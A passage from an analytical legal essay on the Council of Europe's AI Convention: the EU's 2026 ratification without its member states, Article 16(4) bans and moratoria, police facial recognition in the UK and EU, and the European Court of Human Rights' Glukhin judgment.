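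The government plans to legislate for this practice and expand it. When the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, opened a consultation in December 2025, it said it wanted police to use the technology on a "significantly greater scale". Its response of 4 November 2026, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), announced a law with specific powers and duties for the bodies that use the technology. It also promised an independent oversight body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the rules would come through a Police Reform Bill for England and Wales. The commissioner who oversees police biometrics and surveillance cameras supports the plan but wants lawmakers to define the safeguards.

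The Home Office is also considering live facial recognition at transport hubs for immigration enforcement, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026). Unlawful re-entry is not one of the offences listed in Annex II of the AI Act, so police bound by the Act could not use live facial recognition in a station to find people suspected of it.

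Ratifying the Convention would probably not change the outcome for the station. The UK would have to assess and reduce the risks of police use, but under Article 16(4) the government decides whether a use is incompatible with human rights, and it plainly does not think live facial recognition is. Even if it did, it could present the new safeguards and oversight body as "other appropriate measures". The UK would also have to report to the other Parties and have independent oversight, which the planned body might provide.

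### The limit set by the European Court of Human Rights

The European Convention on Human Rights binds the UK and all EU member states, whether or not they join the AI treaty. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) was the first judgment on whether facial recognition is compatible with the human rights convention.

In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of an activist who faced up to five years in prison over peaceful protests. Police found pictures of the journey on Telegram, identified Glukhin and arrested him at an underground station a week later. By his account, officers told him facial recognition cameras had identified him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled object".

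The Strasbourg court unanimously found violations of his rights to private life and freedom of expression. He had protested peacefully and endangered nobody, so using such intrusive technology against him did not meet a "pressing social need". The court also held that states using facial recognition need detailed rules and strong safeguards, and that live use increases the need for safeguards. In its press release, the European Court of Human Rights (2023) called the use of the technology in this case "incompatible with the ideals and values of a democratic society".

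The judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia* did not rule out police facial recognition as such, as Cocito (2024) emphasises. Because the case concerned a peaceful protester and a minor offence, it left open whether police may scan thousands of passers-by to find a murder suspect. It also did not settle whether a judge must approve each operation. The AI Act's conditions resemble the detailed rules the court called for. British practice is more vulnerable to a challenge while it rests on general powers and police policies. A statute with strong enough safeguards would reduce that risk.

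The European Court of Human Rights has no jurisdiction over Canada, Japan or the United States because they do not belong to the Council of Europe, and ratifying the AI Convention would not change that. If police scan a passenger's face in Toronto, Tokyo or Chicago, the passenger has to rely on national law and any other human rights treaties the country has accepted.

### Too permissive or too strict?

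Some critics think the ban on live identification in effect licenses the police to use it. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 calls for a moratorium on the development and use of all biometric technologies, by states and companies, in *European Court of Human Rights*. On this view, a state that wants to be ready for a kidnapping or a terrorist threat will install suitable cameras in every station, and a later government can then find more uses for them.

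Defenders of the Act are right that, legally, it authorises nothing by itself. Police need a national law and permission for each use, and they would face fewer restrictions if the EU repealed the ban. But the concern about cameras remains, because the Act restricts when police may use live identification without limiting how many suitable cameras they install, and it lets companies go on selling the systems.

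The opposite objection is that a fixed ban prevents useful policing. A force that scans a station for a murder suspect could look for a prolific burglar at the same time, with little extra intrusion for everyone else. Some British contributors prefer to regulate the technology through safeguards. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, supports police use that is lawful, proportionate, transparent and properly safeguarded in its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026). Gikay (2026), an academic at Brunel University, proposes an independent oversight body, and authorisation that varies with the risk when police search other organisations' databases.

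Supporters of the ban reply that live scanning searches every passer-by's face, so only a serious purpose can justify it. Police can still look for the burglar in recorded footage or by ordinary methods. The EU can also amend the list if it proves too strict, though so far it has only added bans. The British arrest figures show that live scanning finds wanted people, but not how many the police would have caught anyway, so it is hard to say how much the ban hinders policing in the EU.

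## 2026: the EU joins the Convention without its member states

The EU ratified the Convention on 15 May 2026, before any state had done so. None of its 27 member states has signed, and EU law does not allow them to join unless the EU empowers them. The Convention is not yet in force, so Article 16(4), which requires parties to assess the need for bans, does not yet bind anyone. Once the Convention is in force, the EU will make that assessment on behalf of all 27 states, and a member state will not be able to use the clause to justify its own ban.

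### From signature to ratification

The EU signed the Convention on the day it opened, 5 September 2024, and the Commission proposed in June 2025 that the EU become a Party. The European Parliament gave its required consent on 11 March 2026, with 455 votes in favour, 101 against and 74 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary of the vote. The member states' governments approved on 21 April in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) ("the Decision"). A qualified majority of governments was enough, and national parliaments did not have to ratify. The EU then ratified at a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced.

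On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's registry entry for the Council of Europe treaty listed 21 signatories, of which only the EU had ratified it. The others were 15 of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, and Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

Under Article 30(3), the Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. Four more are needed, at least three of them from member states such as the UK, Norway, Switzerland or Ukraine. The Convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four states had ratified the day after the registry's count, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

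Until then, no Party has to assess or report anything, and the Conference of the Parties does not exist. Like the other signatories, the EU only has to avoid acts that would defeat the Convention's purpose. The EU's bans apply regardless, because they come from the AI Act. ENSURED's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study of the negotiations, concludes that the treaty's future value depends on whether countries outside Europe ratify it. The treaty also still lacks the European ratifications it needs.

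### Why only the EU may join

EU member states cannot join this treaty, although they have all joined the European Convention on Human Rights. This is because Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union ("the Functioning Treaty") gives the EU exclusive external competence, meaning the sole power to conclude an international agreement, where it "may affect common rules or alter their scope". If France could make promises to Japan about AI that conflicted with the AI Act, the rules would no longer be the same across the EU.

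According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), an agreement can have this effect if EU law already covers its field to a large extent. The Commission found that the AI Act covers the Convention's field to that extent. Both texts cover public and private bodies and have similar exclusions, and most of the Convention's principles have a more detailed counterpart in the Act. The governments accepted this reasoning and added that other EU laws, such as those on data protection, discrimination and online platforms, complement the Act.

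Article 3 of the Decision therefore requires the EU to implement the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. De Conca, in *Retroactive Implementation*, argues that the AI Act is the wrong instrument for this because it predates the Convention and is a product safety law. In De Conca's view, product safety law suits hazards that technical and procedural measures can address, but is poorly suited to protecting human rights. This criticism is weaker for the bans than for the rest of the Act, because Article 5 forbids certain practices however well the product works.

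The EU also had to declare how it would treat private companies. It chose to apply Chapters II to VI of the Convention to them through the AI Act, so its duty under Article 16(4) will extend to private uses of AI, such as a supermarket scanning its customers' faces. Norway made the same choice, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures".

National security remains the responsibility of the member states. The Convention exempts it on the understanding that states respect human rights law, and another Party might want to know whether a European intelligence agency does. The Decision bars the Commission, which represents the EU in the Conference, from discussing national security activities or taking a position on them. The member states would not be Parties, although each may send one representative to accompany the Commission.

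### The plan for 27 votes

The governments did not want to give up 27 potential seats for a single vote. Under the Decision, the EU will seek 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state, and the Commission will coordinate with the governments before using them. If the EU fails to get them, the Commission should propose that the member states be allowed to join alongside the EU. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union permits this, since it lets the EU empower its members to act in a field where the EU otherwise has sole power.

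Other Parties have a reason to resist the plan, because the EU would hold 27 of 47 votes, a majority on its own, if all 21 current signatories ratified and every state had one vote. Any one Party could block it, since the Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of the Convention's entry into force. But the other Parties may gain little by refusing, because that could also produce a bloc of 27 European states with one vote each, plus the EU.

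With 27 votes, the EU might be able to pass a non-binding recommendation that Parties should treat social scoring as incompatible with human rights for the purposes of Article 16(4), if the rules of procedure allow decisions by majority.

### A clause with little to govern

The negotiators wrote Article 27(2) of the Convention for a situation that has not arisen, in which EU member states are themselves Parties. It requires those states to apply EU rules "in their mutual relations" on matters the Convention covers, without prejudice to the Convention's object and purpose. They must still apply the Convention fully towards other Parties. If France and Germany were both Parties, the AI Act would govern AI matters between them, but each would have to apply the full Convention towards Japan.

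No EU member state is a Party, and the EU is not one of its own members, so the main rule currently applies to nobody. It would start to apply if the member states joined because the EU had failed to get its 27 votes. The clause also covers other Parties "to the extent that they are bound by such rules". That could include Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which adopt much of the EU's internal market law through the European Economic Area.

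### How the EU can meet Article 16(4)

Article 5 of the AI Act already lists the uses of AI the EU considers unacceptable, and Article 112 requires the Commission to "assess the need for amendment" of that list every year. Article 16(4) of the Convention has similar wording, "assess the need for a moratorium or ban". The Commission's first review found that the original bans missed sexual deepfakes, which is the kind of work Article 16(4) calls for.

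The match is imperfect. Article 112 does not refer to the Convention or mention a moratorium, so the Commission could complete its review without considering a temporary halt. The yearly duty also lasts only as long as the Commission keeps its delegated powers to update parts of the Act. Those powers run for five years from August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the governments object. If the yearly review ended, the EU would still have to evaluate the Act every four years. Article 16(4) sets no timetable, so the longer interval would not in itself breach it.

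The European Commission expects to monitor the Convention's implementation at EU level itself. But Article 26 of the Convention requires an independent and impartial oversight mechanism, and the Commission would be overseeing an assessment that it had carried out. The EU could avoid this problem by giving the oversight role to the EDPS, which already supervises the EU institutions' use of AI under the Act.

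### If the EU repealed the ban on scraping

Suppose the Convention is in force and the EU deletes the ban on untargeted scraping of facial images because companies have complained that it holds back European AI. Would the EU breach the Convention?

Repealing the ban would not in itself breach the Convention. Article 16(4) obliges a Party to assess the need for a ban, and no other article forbids a Party from weakening the protection it already offers. But the EU could hardly claim that it had never considered scraping incompatible with human rights. The preamble to the AI Act justifies the ban on the grounds that scraping adds to the feeling of mass surveillance and can lead to "gross violations of fundamental rights". The EU would therefore have to reassess the practice before dropping the ban. If it concluded that data protection law was enough, it could call that law an "other appropriate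 measure" and cite the Dutch fine against Clearview AI in support.

If the EU repealed the ban without any assessment, another Party could reasonably accuse it of a breach. The case would be stronger if the EU weakened data protection law at the same time, because Article 11 of the Convention requires measures that protect privacy and personal data. The other Party's remedies would be negotiation and discussion in the Conference.

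A company or citizen almost certainly could not use Article 16(4) to restore the ban under EU law. Under Article 216(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions and its member states. They also rank above ordinary EU legislation, so the EU's Court of Justice can in principle annul a regulation that conflicts with one. As a rule, however, the court does this only where the treaty provision is unconditional and sufficiently precise. Article 16(4) would almost certainly fail that test because it leaves so much to the Party's judgement.

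The ban's real protection is the EU's legislative procedure. Parliament and a qualified majority of governments would both have to agree to the repeal.

### Could a member state ban more?

The AI Act allows call centres to use software that infers their customers' emotions, but classes it as high-risk and sets requirements it must meet. A member state might consider this use incompatible with human rights and want to ban it.

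Parona foresaw this kind of conflict. He thought a national authority might realistically use Article 16(4) to ban a system that the AI Act does not prohibit and that meets all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Under the Convention, a Party judges each use as it arises, while the Act sorts uses into categories in advance and so accepts the risks of those it permits. Parona found a partial answer in Article 27(1) of the Convention, which lets Parties with an earlier agreement on the same matters keep applying it among themselves, if doing so is not inconsistent with the Convention's object and purpose.

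Presno Linera and Meuwese (2025) argued in *Regulating AI from Europe* that if a member state finds the AI Act's standard too low to fulfil its duties under the Convention, this "can ultimately serve to improve the legal environment". Parona agreed. Because the EU reviews the Act regularly, he reasoned, one state's objection could lead to stronger protection everywhere, for example against systems that escape the high-risk rules because they play only a supporting role in a decision.

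Both works assumed that member states would have duties of their own under the Convention. Since the Decision, the EU is a Party but its member states are not, so the EU decides whether a use is incompatible and what to do about it. Article 216(2) makes the Convention binding on member states within the EU's legal order, but it does not make them Parties or give them the EU's right to decide. A government that dislikes emotion recognition in call centres can still press the Commission to add it to the list at the next yearly review. That part of Presno Linera and Meuwese's argument still holds, but the government would be doing ordinary lobbying with no treaty duty behind it.

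The national ban would then have to be compatible with the AI Act, which mostly rests on full harmonisation. Under full harmonisation, member states may not adopt stricter or looser rules on the same matter unless the Act allows it. Presno Linera and Meuwese noted that, for this reason, member states would have found it hard to comply with an early draft of the Convention that required each Party to be able to ban harmful systems. If a state banned the call-centre software anyway, the supplier could ask a national court to set the ban aside, and the Commission could take the state to the Court of Justice.

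The Act does leave some openings for stricter national rules:

- **Live biometric identification.** A member state may restrict police use further than Article 5 does, or rule it out by passing no law to authorise it.
- **Identification from recorded footage.** Here too, a member state may adopt stricter laws on use.
- **Work.** Member states may keep or adopt laws that protect workers better when employers use AI.
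- **Individual high-risk systems.** A national authority can require changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights. It must inform the Commission, which decides whether the measure was justified.

A member state may therefore keep live facial recognition out of all its railway stations, but it may not use the AI Act to impose a general ban on emotion recognition for call-centre customers. The power over individual systems, which the Act itself grants, comes closest to Parona's scenario.

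Authorities can also act against uses of AI under data protection law. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority fined a bank 250 million forints for using AI to analyse the emotions of customers who called. Such a fine applies existing EU law to one company's conduct, so it does not require Article 16(4) or a new national ban.

Article 22 of the Convention does not remove these limits, although it preserves each Party's freedom to "grant a wider measure of protection". It is only a rule for interpreting the Convention. It stops anyone from arguing that the Convention forbids stricter protection, but it cannot restore a power that member states have given up under EU law. Moreover, the "Party" here is the EU. Parona suggests that the AI Act, with its more detailed and enforceable rules, could itself be the wider protection that Article 22 allows.

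Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs from EU law on policing, which complicates the arrangement. For example, the EU cannot use the ban on live biometric identification to implement the Convention for the Danish police. The Decision does not mention either country, so it leaves open who would assess whether a ban is needed there.

### How bans could still enter the Convention

Adding a list of bans to the Convention would require an amendment, which any Party, the Committee of Ministers or the Conference can propose under Article 28. The Committee of Ministers must approve the amendment. EU member states hold 27 of the committee's 46 seats, so they would have great influence over that decision even though they are not Parties. The amendment then takes effect only after every Party has accepted it, so a single Party that wanted to keep using a practice could block a ban on it.

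A separate protocol, like the one on human cloning, would avoid this veto. Article 23 makes the Conference responsible for considering such additions to the treaty. The EU would have an interest in a protocol modelled on Article 5 of the AI Act, since its companies already have to obey those bans and their foreign competitors often do not.

The Decision does not settle who would negotiate for Europe. The governments wanted to keep a "direct and active role" and agreed that the EU should re-examine the division of powers for each new agreement and amendment. For a protocol against social scoring or untargeted scraping, the EU would have a strong claim to negotiate alone, because the AI Act already regulates both practices and leaves member states little freedom. Member states would have a better claim to a role in negotiating a protocol on police facial recognition. The Court of Justice held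 in 1993 that the EU's power is not exclusive where its own rules and the treaty both set only minimum standards, and the AI Act's rule on live identification works much like a minimum standard. If a protocol covered surveillance for national security, the member states would have to negotiate that part themselves.
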